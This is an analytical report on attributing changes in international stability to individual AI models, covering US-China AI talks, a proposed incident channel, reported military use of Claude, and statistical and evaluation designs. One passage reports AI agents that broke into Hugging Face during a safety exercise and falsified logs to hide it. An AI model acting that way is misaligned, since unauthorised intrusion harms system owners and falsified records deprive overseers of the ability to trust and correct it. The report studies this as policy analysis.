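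The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but not AI. Both Bessent and Guo said that the two countries would hold AI talks, so the White House left an agreed item out of its summary. The omission therefore does not make an explanation in which AI mattered to Washington fail a hoop test. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' published accounts and finds that they meant different things by "stability". For both reasons, an evaluator should never rely on one government's account alone.

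### Did later events lead to the incident channel?

The attack on Hugging Face is an obvious candidate, because it was the kind of event the channel is meant for reporting. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites would be a likely reason to use the channel.

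However, officials were already discussing such a channel before the attack. The American official quoted in May wanted one, and a researcher at Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, had suggested a no-blame hotline for suspected AI incidents. Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry* reported before the summit that both sides were considering talks about models "behaving unexpectedly". The attack could still have made the channel more urgent or more formal.

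Bessent's own remarks are only weak evidence that the attack on Hugging Face was a cause. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he lists "uncontrollable agents" among the dangers that the two sides should discuss, but he mentions Hugging Face only to argue that OpenAI's managers were responsible for the attack. A much stronger test would compare American drafts of the proposal from before 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, with drafts from August. If agents appeared only in the later drafts, and officials' notes cited the attack, the case would be strong.

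There is less evidence for Astra. OpenAI released it in time to influence the September talks, and had classified it as its first model with critical cyber capabilities. But Reuters' sources had described plans for those talks in July, so Astra can't be why they took place. It might have affected what officials said, but finding out would require minutes of the talks.

The developers' calls for a slower pace do not explain the outcome well. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that President Trump had resisted such calls because he thought a slowdown would help China catch up. Bessent said that the companies could slow down whenever they wanted. The published agreement does not limit development. The calls may have made officials keener to announce something on safety, but that would be a minor contribution.

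Chinese officials may also have become more worried about their own industry. *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*, in The News, quotes Bessent as saying in October that they "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". If he was right, Chinese models belong on the list of causes too, though he had an interest in presenting the talks as something China needed.

### Was the dialogue part of a trade bargain?

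Trade bargaining could mean two things here. Trade talks may have provided the people and the occasion for an AI agreement, or one side may have accepted the AI dialogue in return for a trade concession. The record supports the first explanation much better.

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the talks on both AI and trade. They negotiated for 12 hours in New York on 20 September, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Sedensky reports that they also agreed that day to put a new Board of Trade into operation. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes AI as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. The leaders then announced the AI dialogue alongside tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods.

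A bargain linking AI safety to chip exports is harder to believe because officials kept chip export controls out of the AI talks in New York, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 16 November the United States tightened controls again, this time on remote access to advanced chips. Three days later Xi still called for more coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That counts slightly against a simple exchange of AI talks for chips, but Beijing still had reasons to cooperate. The trade truce was due to expire in January, and one economist argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Beijing wanted to prevent further controls.

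The two governments reached a trade truce in autumn 2025 without opening AI talks, so trade bargaining alone was not enough to start them then. A reasonable hypothesis is that a planned summit, negotiators who already met regularly, and new alarm about AI were together enough by May 2026. If the summit and the regular meetings would not have been enough without the alarm, and Mythos caused most of that alarm, then Mythos was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to start the talks.

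| Candidate cause | Agreement in May to open talks | Incident channel in September |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Supported as a contribution | Probably contributed, since officials wanted a channel in May |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Ruled out by the date | Open |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ruled out, though expectations of such models are not | Open, with no direct evidence |
| Calls for a slower pace | Ruled out for the September calls | Little support |
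| Trade bargaining | Supported as the occasion; an exchange of concessions is open | The same |

None of this rules out that the dialogue would have begun without Mythos. Another alarming model might have had the same effect a few weeks later.

### What happened in November

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He said Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

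The leaders did discuss AI there on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the two governments did not include it in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xi said more generally that AI should remain under human control.

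It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange they had promised by November. An evaluator should record the leaders' conversation, the promised exchange and a working incident channel as three separate outcomes. The channel may take the longest to judge, because the governments could open a line and then not use it. Rush Doshi, a former American official, told Mint that Chinese officials had not answered existing crisis lines after an aircraft collision in 2001 or when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Even strong evidence that Mythos led to the dialogue would therefore not show that Mythos had made relations more stable.

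### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Military decisions are harder to trace because the most useful records are secret. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on 3 January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the armed forces had used Claude in the operation, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a data company. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the Journal reported that the American command in the region had used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Washington Post reported that Palantir's Maven system, which included Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets.

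Public statements by Anthropic and the armed forces confirmed much less.

| Claim | Reported | Confirmed in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American defence agencies use Claude | Yes | Yes: Anthropic named intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses |
| They used Claude in the Venezuelan raid | Yes, from unnamed sources | No: Anthropic declined to comment on any particular operation |
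| They used AI in the war with Iran | Yes | Yes: the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said so |
| They used Claude in that war | Yes, from unnamed sources | Not by Cooper, who spoke only of "advanced AI tools" |
| Claude changed a decision | Not established | No |

Even full confirmation that officers used Claude would not show that Claude changed their decision. The claim would pass a hoop test, a condition it must meet to be true, because a model can't change a decision through advice that nobody requested. But a staff officer might use Claude to summarise reports on a target that commanders had approved weeks before.

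The evaluator also has to specify which decision to trace. The president's decision to attack, a general's choice of plan and an officer's choice of target involve different people and records. Claude could have had no effect on the decision to go to war but a large effect on how many targets the forces struck on the first day.

Suppose Claude produces a list of 100 targets. Analysts had already put 80 of them on an earlier list, and other software finds 15 more before the strikes begin, so only five depend on Claude. If commanders reject three of those, Claude added two targets to the attack. Claude may still have changed the order or speed of the other strikes, so the evaluator needs the timing of the strikes as well as the names of the targets.

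| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Time-stamped questions to Claude and its answers, with the model version | What Claude recommended, and when |
| Plans and target lists from before and after each answer | Whether anything changed |
| Access records and briefing papers | Whether the advice reached the person who decided |
| Approvals and rejections, with reasons | Whether officers relied on Claude or on other intelligence |
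| Results from analysts and other software on the same question | What the forces would have known without Claude |
| Separate interviews with the officers involved | How they remember the decision, before they can agree on one account |

Anthropic is unlikely to hold most of these records, since the armed forces used Claude on classified networks through Palantir's product. Military investigators, or legislators with security clearances, would have to obtain them from the Pentagon and Palantir. They could publish a finding, such as the number of targets that appeared only after Claude suggested them, without revealing the targets.

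For example, the evaluator would need another government's own files to find out whether the news reports led it to move its missile launchers more often, because its planners could have reacted to the reports even if the reports were wrong.

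## Why is it hard to attribute a strategic shift to one system?

Even with both governments' files, an evaluator could explain only one decision at a time. A strategic shift is a lasting change in how often wars, crises or hostile acts occur, and it can come from many decisions in many countries. To attribute such a shift to one AI system, an evaluator has to show that the rate changed and would not have changed without that system. Crises are so rare that detecting a change in their rate can take decades, and by then developers will have released hundreds of other models.

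### How long it takes to detect a change

Suppose crises occur randomly and independently at an average rate of λ a year (a Poisson process). Over T years, the expected number of crises is λT, with a standard deviation of √(λT). If an AI model multiplies the rate by r, the expected number becomes rλT and the standard deviation becomes √(rλT).

The evaluator decides in advance how many crises would count as evidence of an increase. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, this threshold has to be z_α = 1.645 standard deviations above the usual number:

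threshold = λT + z_α√(λT)

For an 80% chance of detecting a real increase, the new expected number has to be z_β = 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold:

rλT = λT + z_α√(λT) + z_β√(rλT)

Solving for T gives

T = (z_α + z_β√r)² / (λ(r − 1)²)

For a 20% rise, r is 1.2 and T is about 165/λ years.

| Event | Usual rate | Time to detect a 20% rise | A 50% rise | A doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
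| Interstate wars | 0.5 a year | 330 years | 57 years | 16 years |
| International crises | 5 a year | 33 years | 5.7 years | 1.6 years |
| Reported incidents, such as intrusions by AI agents | 50 a year | 3.3 years | 7 months | 2 months |

The rates for wars and crises roughly match the historical records, while the rate for incidents is invented. The formula also works for a model that makes crises rarer. A 20% fall in the rate takes about 144/λ years to detect, or 29 years for crises, so a developer would struggle to prove that its model had made the world more stable.

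These times are optimistic because they assume the evaluator knows λ exactly. If the evaluator has to estimate it from an equally long period before the release, T roughly doubles, and detecting a 20% rise in crises would take 68 years of records before the release and 68 after. The formula also assumes crises don't cluster. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) finds that the gaps between interstate conflicts follow a power law, which means conflicts come in bursts with some very long gaps between them. If clustering doubled the variance of the yearly counts, T would double again.

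### What two centuries of wars show

Researchers have spent years looking for a change in how often large wars occur that would be much bigger than any single AI model is likely to cause. Relatively few large interstate wars have occurred since 1945, a pattern often called the long peace. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tested whether this could be due to chance, counting a war as large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

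Although the rate fell by half, Clauset found that a peace this long was not unusual in simulated histories where the risk of war never changed. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to differ from chance by the usual standard. The formula above, which treats the earlier rate as known, gives about 116 years in total, so the long wait isn't just a result of his method. Clauset, quoted by CU Boulder (2018), writes that human decisions shape particular wars, but that the international system seems to moderate the long-term impact of individuals and coalitions. If he is right, the system may also moderate the impact of one AI model.

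Other researchers did find a change when they studied the whole range of war sizes. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) identifies 1950 as the most likely date at which wars became less deadly. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) also finds a change around 1950, and others around the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. But Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, 30 years later.

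The answer also depends on which wars count. *Is War in Decline?* (2025), a review of the evidence, concludes that wars between great powers have declined since 1945 but war in general may not have.

A study can fail to detect a change that did occur. A book review from PRIO criticises the political scientist Bear Braumoeller for concluding that war sizes followed the same pattern before and after the Second World War because he could not reject that hypothesis. An evaluator who sees no rise in crises two years after an AI system's release could make the same mistake by concluding that the system had no effect.

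Counting deaths instead of wars makes the problem worse. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) puts the median interstate war since 1823 at 7,900 battle deaths and the Second World War at more than 16 million. Above about 7,000 deaths, the share of wars with at least x deaths falls roughly in proportion to x^−0.53. Wars ten times as large are therefore about 30% as common, and one new war can cause more deaths than all the others in the record combined. With an exponent this low, the average number of deaths per war does not converge as more wars are added, so an evaluator could not tell whether a model had raised it by 20%.

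The best way to deal with scarce data is to add other kinds of information. Clauset told Nautilus that data on where wars took place, who fought them and why might shorten the 100 to 140 years. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) combines battle deaths with the frequency of the word "anti-war" in published text, on the assumption that both reflect the same underlying change. An evaluator could similarly combine data on rare crises with data on frequent events, such as new export controls. But if a trade dispute led to more export controls without affecting crises, the combined estimate would be more precise and yet partly measure the effect of the dispute.

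Naming likely dates in advance also helps. *Pi-Change* (2026) used the starts of the two world wars as candidate dates in an analysis of combat deaths, and its results gave some support to the long peace hypothesis. AI release dates are less useful because they are so frequent that almost any change will come soon after one.

### A new leading model every seven weeks

GPT-4 was unusually easy to isolate from its competitors. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by mid-2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

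At that pace, the lead would change about 25 times in the 3.3 years needed to detect a 20% rise in incidents, and about 245 times in the 33 years needed to detect the same rise in crises. An evaluator who looked only at the seven weeks of one model's lead would expect about seven incidents at the usual rate. The model would have to more than double that rate for the evaluator to have a good chance of noticing the increase.

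Developers sometimes release AI systems on the same day. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were both released on 5 February 2026, with scores of 155.9 and 155.3. Within the next two weeks, Z.ai, Alibaba, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also released models. If tension between two countries had risen that month, its timing could at best have shown the combined effect of all these releases.

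An evaluator can separate the effects of two AI systems only if the systems reached different people or did different things. For example, armies can run Z.ai's GLM-5 on their own computers because the company published its weights, while access to Claude Opus 4.6 depends on Anthropic. A rise in misuse among groups that Anthropic had successfully blocked would point towards GLM-5. This comparison would not help if the general pace of releases alarmed a government that paid little attention to which company made which model.

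### When a competitor would have followed anyway

Suppose a release raises the rate of some event from λ₀ to λ₁. Without it, a competitor would have released a comparable model after a lead time of L years and raised the rate by the same amount. The two worlds then differ only during the lead time, so the release adds about

(λ₁ − λ₀) × L

events. If incidents rise from 50 to 60 a year, there will be 20 more of them over two years than in a world without any such model. But if a comparable model would have followed after four months, the release itself added only 10 × 4/12 = 3.3 of the 20.

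The relevant lead time depends on who could use the substitute. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It separately finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

| What would have replaced the model | Lead time | Incidents added at ten a year |
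|---|---|---|
| The next model to lead the index | 7 weeks | 1.3 |
| An open-weight model | 4 months | 3.3 |
| A Chinese model | 7 months | 5.8 |
| Nothing comparable for as long as GPT-4 led | 1 year | 10 |

The seven-week lag might apply to a hacker who could easily switch from one American service to another, but seven months would be a better starting estimate for a Chinese ministry that wanted a domestic model. Both lags come from a general index, and a competitor could match a model's overall score long before matching its ability to break into networks.

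The formula also assumes that the extra events stop once the worlds become alike again. But a war that begins during the four months doesn't end when the competitor's model arrives, and a treaty signed in that time may last for decades.

Racing creates a more serious error because the release can itself shorten the lead time. Suppose a competitor would have taken 12 months to release a comparable model, but hurries in response to the first release and takes only four. An evaluator who uses the actual four-month lead attributes 3.3 extra incidents to the first release. The correct figure is ten, because without that release the rate would have stayed at 50 incidents a year for the full 12 months.

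The effect can continue into the next generation. If that generation would raise the rate from 60 to 72 incidents a year, and the race brings it forward by six months, that adds 12 × 6/12 = 6 more incidents, for a total of 16, almost five times the first estimate. A short lead time could therefore mean either that the release made little difference or that it started a race.

The best evidence of how a release affected competitors is what they had planned before it. If a company had already finished training its own model, the release can't have prompted that training, though it may have led the company to shorten the safety tests that followed. Board papers, chip orders and dated training records could show the original schedule. Competitors have little reason to hand them over, but a regulator might be able to demand them.

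### Marginal risk, and why every developer can excuse itself

Developers and researchers often deal with substitution by estimating marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for doing this with open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps. The table applies them to an army that might use a new model to find a rival's mobile missile launchers.

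| Step | Question in this case |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Which army could find which launchers, and how quickly? |
| Assess the existing risk | How many could it already find with satellites and older software? |
| Assess existing defences | How well do decoys and frequent moves protect the launchers? |
| Show the marginal risk | How many more could the army find with the model? |
| Assess how hard it is to defend against the added risk | Could the rival move its launchers more often, and at what cost? |
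| State the uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the answer? |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons and found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk. They also found that some disagreements arose because researchers had studied different steps of the framework under different assumptions. Both findings are discouraging for attempts to measure effects on international stability, where there is no established way to measure even the existing risk.

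Each developer can also use the comparison with existing models as an excuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats the added risk as minimal if a model only replicates what is already available. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that co-authored the paper, publishes open-weight models and so benefits from this reasoning. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose regulators allow any release that raises a risk by less than 5% over existing models. If 17 successive models each raise it by 3%, all of them pass, but the risk ends up 1.03¹⁷ = 1.65 times as high as at the start.

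A developer has an even stronger excuse when several release at once. Suppose ten companies release similar models in the same week, incidents rise from 50 to 60 a year, and any one of the models would have caused the whole rise on its own. Without any one company's release, there would still have been 60 incidents, so each company's marginal effect is zero, even though together they added ten incidents a year.

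One response is to divide the joint effect among the companies. Economists do this with the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over every possible order of arrival. In this example, the first of the ten companies to arrive adds ten incidents a year and the others add none. Each company comes first in a tenth of the orders, so its share is one incident a year. This is a reasonable way to divide a fine, but a company can't use it to predict what would happen if it alone held back.

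Regulators can instead ask what would happen if all developers had to follow the same rule. A company can't then excuse itself by pointing to its rivals, because the rule would bind them too. Regulators can also compare every new model with the same baseline, such as the models available on 1 January 2024. They will then notice the 65% rise that 17 separate comparisons would hide.

### Secrecy and delay

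If only some events become public, an evaluator needs more time to detect a change. If the public learns of one incident in ten, the visible rate is five a year instead of 50, and detecting a 20% rise takes 33 years instead of 3.3. More disclosure can also look like more incidents, as in developers' threat reports.

Secret use of a model also leads evaluators to underestimate its effect. Suppose an evaluator compares ministries that use a model with ministries that appear not to, but 30% of the second group use it secretly. If the model affects secret and open users equally, the measured difference is only 70% of the real effect. The evaluator then needs about twice as many ministries (1/0.7² ≈ 2) to detect the effect.

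The best reply is to count events that governments find hard to hide, such as expelled diplomats or cancelled talks. Governments will also release some secret files eventually. British ministries normally transfer their records to the National Archives after 20 years, so a file from the spring of GPT-4's release might become public in 2043, unless officials decide to keep it closed longer. That would help historians but come far too late for anyone deciding about the next model.

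Some effects take years to appear even when nobody hides anything. In *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, a 2024 talk, Joel Leibo compares AI to social media, which affected society only after people changed their behaviour in response to it. He expects such changes to take months or a few years, because each person who changes gives others more reason to do the same. His example is an AI assistant that books a dozen restaurants and cancels all but one. A restaurant can tolerate this from one customer, but if everyone does it, restaurants will have to charge for cancellations or stop taking bookings by telephone.

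Suppose ten armies differ in how readily they would let AI choose targets. One would do it as soon as a good enough model appears, another after one army has done it, another after two have, and so on. A single release could then lead all ten to do it, perhaps over a decade. But if the second army waits for two others instead of one, only the first army would adopt the practice. The size of the release's effect therefore depends on a detail of one army's policy that an evaluator would have no reason to examine at the time.

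A delay also makes the cause harder to identify. If an effect takes five years to appear, about 36 other models will have taken the lead by then at the pace of 2024 to 2026. The first army may have adopted its system because of one model, while the second may have compared products based on four later ones.

Leibo proposes agent-based modelling, in which simulated people or organisations interact and the researcher watches what patterns develop. He expects such simulations to improve as AI does. They could help researchers find out which armies' policies matter most in an example like the one above. They would be less reliable for predicting how many armies would follow the first, because researchers have few past cases to check the prediction against.

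### States that react to the evaluation

An evaluation of an AI model can change the stability it is meant to measure, because governments can read it and act on it. Suppose that a model's release raises the chance of a rival dispersing its missile launchers from 10% to 20%. An evaluator then publishes a report that the model is good at finding launchers, and the chance rises to 35%. Someone who studies the case later will see a rise of 25 percentage points, of which the report caused 15.

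A report can also prevent what it predicts. If it warns that a release is likely to cause a dispute between two governments over hacking, they might open a hotline. If the hotline prevents the dispute, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful.

Governments may also misrepresent their reactions to influence the evaluation. If regulators delay any American model that seems likely to alarm China, Chinese officials who want more time for their own companies could threaten to put forces on alert if a model is released, even if it doesn't worry them. A government that wants an ally to release a model could keep quiet about its fears.

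An evaluator can reduce this problem by giving more weight to actions that use up a government's resources. A speech takes almost none, but moving missile launchers every night for six months uses fuel, wears out vehicles and tires crews. The evaluator can also deposit a forecast with a trusted third party before the release and publish it a year later, so that governments can't react to it in the meantime. However, if the forecast contains a serious warning, keeping it sealed could be dangerous. The evaluator would then have to warn the governments, and nobody would find out whether the forecast was right.

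### What climate attribution offers

Climate scientists also have only one world to observe, but they routinely estimate how much human emissions contributed to a particular heatwave. They run a climate model many times with the emissions and many times without them. If the heatwave occurs in a share p₁ of the runs with emissions and p₀ of those without, the attributable fraction is

1 − p₀/p₁

If the shares are 4% and 1%, the attributable fraction is 75%. In 2004 Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen estimated that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a European summer as hot as 2003's. A doubling corresponds to an attributable fraction of 50%.

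The attributable fraction is useful for AI because analysts can estimate how much a model raised the probability of a type of crisis without having to determine whether it caused a particular one. If the probability of a crisis within two years is 10% without the model and 12% with it, the attributable fraction is 1 − 10/12, or about 17%.

The chance that the model caused a given crisis may be higher than 17%. Suppose that in 100 possible futures the model causes five crises and prevents three. The number of futures with a crisis rises from 10 to 12, so the attributable fraction is still 17%. But the model caused five of those 12 crises, or 42%. The two percentages would be equal only if the model never prevented a crisis, which is doubtful because it might also improve early warning.

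Finding p₀ is much harder for a crisis than for a heatwave. Climate models use the physics of how air, water and heat move, and scientists can check them against decades of weather records. Carbon dioxide traps heat the same way whatever people believe about it. There are no comparable equations for how a cabinet responds to a rival's new software, and its response may change once its members know what the rival expects.

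Simulations in which language models play states do not yet solve this attribution problem. In Payne's wargames, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 differed by 22 percentage points in how often they reached the level of a limited nuclear strike, which is larger than most effects an evaluator would want to measure.

Experts can estimate p₀, but only imprecisely. Suppose p₁ is 12% and experts put p₀ anywhere from 6% to 15%. The attributable fraction then ranges from 50% down to −25%, where a negative figure means the model made a crisis less likely. Climate scientists can also divide responsibility among countries more easily, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, whereas the effect of an AI model depends on which other models exist.

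### Claims that an evaluator can still support

An evaluator can attribute a shift to a class of models instead of a single release. The class might be all models that can find serious flaws in widely used software without human help. Substitution within the class then doesn't matter, and the total effect is likely to be larger and easier to detect. If such models together doubled the rate of crises, the evaluator could detect the increase in about 1.6 years, compared with 33 years for a single model that raised the rate by 20%. The evaluator has to define the class before looking at the results, because otherwise it will be tempting to include only models that came before bad news. A finding about a class can support a treaty or an industry-wide rule, but one developer can't use it to decide whether to delay a launch.

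Evaluators can often make a strong claim about a single model's effect on an early step in the causal chain. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. An increase that large can be detected without years of data. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find flaws, so it is a plausible cause of much of the rise, though other models may have contributed. The figures don't show whether attackers exploited the flaws first or whether any government felt safer. An evaluator could therefore claim that Mythos probably sped up the discovery of flaws, while leaving open how it affected relations between states.

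The evaluator can also report bounds, the lowest and highest effects that fit the evidence. Suppose there are 14 crises in the two years after a release, compared with a usual ten. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying number runs from about 7.7 to 23.5, so the data fit anything from a 23% fall to a 135% rise. Reporting this range is more informative than calling the rise "not statistically significant", which readers could take to mean that the model was harmless.

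Bounds are especially useful when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose no nuclear alert occurred within seven weeks of any of the 17 times a new system took the top spot on Epoch AI's index. If each of those releases had carried a 16% risk of an alert, the chance of seeing none would be 0.84¹⁷, or about 5%. The record would therefore be weak evidence of safety, since it could rule out only risks above roughly one in six per release.

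A regulator can sometimes make a decision even when the range of estimates is wide. In the example of lead times, a release added between 1.3 and 10 incidents, depending on what would have replaced it. If the regulator would delay a release only if it added 15 or more, it doesn't need to know where in that range the true figure lies. But racing could raise the total to 16, so the regulator should find out when the competitor had planned to release its model before deciding.

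## What would a credible evaluation look like, and who could run it?

Before a release, an evaluator needs competitors' release plans, which are hard to reconstruct later, as well as forecasts, baseline figures and a fixed plan for judging the results. The protocol below covers an imagined model that can find and exploit flaws in software. Its developer, in country A, intends to offer it to firms in A on 1 September 2027. Firms in ten allied countries also want it, but country B, a rival, won't get it.

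### A protocol with dates

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Name the decision: whether to widen, keep, narrow or pause access a year later |
| 1 April | Choose the causal routes and publicly register the indicators and comparisons |
| 1 May | Collect forecasts for three options: A only, A and its allies together, or a six-month delay for everyone |
| 1 July | Finish recording two years of baseline figures and fix the thresholds |
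| 15 August | Draw lots for early access among organisations in A |
| 1 September | Release the model and start the access log |
| 1 October | First review |
| 1 December | Give access to the organisations that had to wait |
| 1 March 2028 | Second review |
| 1 March 2029 | Third review |

The decision comes first because it determines which comparisons matter. To advise on access in March 2028, the evaluator needs to know what the model does for firms that have it and how governments react to being left out. Estimating what would have happened if nobody had ever built such a model would be interesting but isn't necessary.

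The most relevant routes here seem to be cyber attack and defence, dependence on foreign access, and racing. The evaluator can leave out influence operations and advice to officials, since the customers will use the model on software. Leaving out military use would be much harder to defend if A's armed forces were also customers.

The evaluator could publicly register what it will measure, for the same reason that it would name the main comparison before a wargame. The measures could be the time organisations take to repair serious flaws, the number of intrusions, B's contracts for its own security models, and protests from allied governments.

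The evaluator also asks other developers, in confidence, when they expect to release a comparable system. Some will refuse, but competitors sometimes share confidential information with the same outside evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided non-public information for a joint assessment, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### Who gets access, and when

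The access log records the country, sector, date, model version and safeguards in force for each customer. It should also record refusals, because an allied government's protest is easier to interpret if evaluators can see from the log that the developer had turned away three of that country's banks.

Suppose 120 hospitals and power companies in A apply, but the developer can support only 60 at first. If it chooses those 60 by lot and gives the others access three months later, the evaluator has two comparable groups until December. With 60 organisations in each group, there is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, or about ten days if repair times have a standard deviation of 20 days.

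Waiting could be dangerous for a hospital. If the model finds a flaw that attackers are already using, the developer should warn everyone immediately, even though this makes the groups more alike. Updates to shared software also make the groups more alike, so the evaluator should measure repairs to each organisation's own programs and settings.

Drawing lots among allied countries is harder to justify, although it could produce strong evidence. Ten countries can be split into an early group of five and a late group of five in 252 ways, so if every early country changed more than every late one, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 252. But a government that lost a lottery for protection against hackers might trust A less, and the lottery would then cause some of the distrust it was meant to measure. One published date for all ten allies would be safer, but it would remove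 the comparison between early and late groups.

### When to widen, narrow or pause access

The first review can narrow or pause access but not widen it, because serious misuse may appear within weeks while benefits take longer to establish. Reviewers also need to limit false alarms. If they check three danger signs at each of three reviews, and each of the nine independent checks has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. To keep that chance below 5%, they can set the rate for each check at 5%/9, or about 0.56%.

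A false-alarm limit that strict makes a real increase easier to miss. Suppose security agencies report an average of 24 serious intrusions into networks in A and B every six months, with random variation. At that rate, the chance of 38 or more is about 0.5%, so a threshold of 38 meets the limit. But if the underlying rate rose by half, to 36, the count would reach 38 only 39% of the time. A threshold of 33 would catch the rise 71% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. The evaluator can start an investigation at 33 and trigger a pause at 38.

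The routes can also require opposite responses, since more intrusions are a reason to narrow access and protests from excluded allies are a reason to widen it. The evaluator has to rank these signals in advance, or the developer can choose whichever it prefers. In this table, the first row that applies determines the response on 1 March 2028.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| At least 38 intrusions | Pause |
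| A customer has used the model in an attack | Narrow access to similar customers |
| 33 to 37 intrusions | Investigate before any widening |
| Fewer than 33, and clearly faster repairs | Widen access to the ten allies |
| Fewer than 33, but no clear benefit | Keep access as it is |

A pause should mean no new customers and no help with writing attacks. Cutting off every user overnight could alarm allies, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. Even a limited pause would be impossible for a model with published weights.

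By the third review, in March 2029, the lead among AI models will have changed about 11 times if the pace of 2024 to 2026 continues. Reviewers can by then look for crises and lasting changes in policy, but they will probably learn more about this class of models than about the model released in 2027.

### A format for the results

Readers should be able to see what changed, how much of the change the evaluator attributes to the model, and what else could explain it. The results of the second review might look like this:

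| Measure | Observed change | Estimated effect | 95% range | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to repair a serious flaw | From 40 to 27 with access, and from 40 to 36 without | 9 days faster | 2 to 16 days faster | Shared warnings may hide part of the benefit |
| B's contracts for its own security models, per six months | From 10 to 18 | 3 more | 4 fewer to 13 more | B's government had already planned a bigger budget |
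| Protests by allied governments, per six months | From 1 to 4 | No estimate, but two protests cite the model | Not available | A trade dispute with A |
| Crises between A and B, per six months | None in either period | None detected | Up to 3 crises would be consistent with the data | Too little time has passed |

The estimated effect on B's contracts is only three, since 15 were expected from the earlier trend, and the range includes zero. A journalist could still truthfully write that B's contracts had nearly doubled. The result for crises is even weaker.

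The evaluator should also mark any conclusion that readers can't check. In a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR tried to indicate every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence. The evaluator could do the same here with an extra column.

### Comparing the possible evaluators

| Evaluator | Access | Independence | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best for usage data and launch plans | Low: it has an interest in the result | Strong on the model, usually weaker on foreign governments |
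| Government | Intelligence, and sometimes power to demand records | Low: it sees one side and has its own interests | Strong on rivals, uneven on AI |
| Independent evaluator | Whatever the developer allows | Medium: depends on its funding and contract | Strong on models, but would need specialists in international relations |
| International body | Whatever governments and companies provide | Potentially high, but governments set its mandate | Broad, though often slow |

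Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that developers still do much of the safety testing themselves. Outside evaluators also have less experience with questions about international stability than their reputation might suggest. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, says it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the setting of the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, adds that testing several interacting agents instead of one model introduces more sources of variation. An evaluation that also had to account for foreign governments would have many more.

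Dividing the work makes sense. The developer would supply the log, and an independent evaluator would analyse it with conflict researchers. Officials with security clearance, preferably in more than one country, could check the findings against intelligence. An international body could hold the registered plan, which would make it harder for any participant to change the question after seeing the results.

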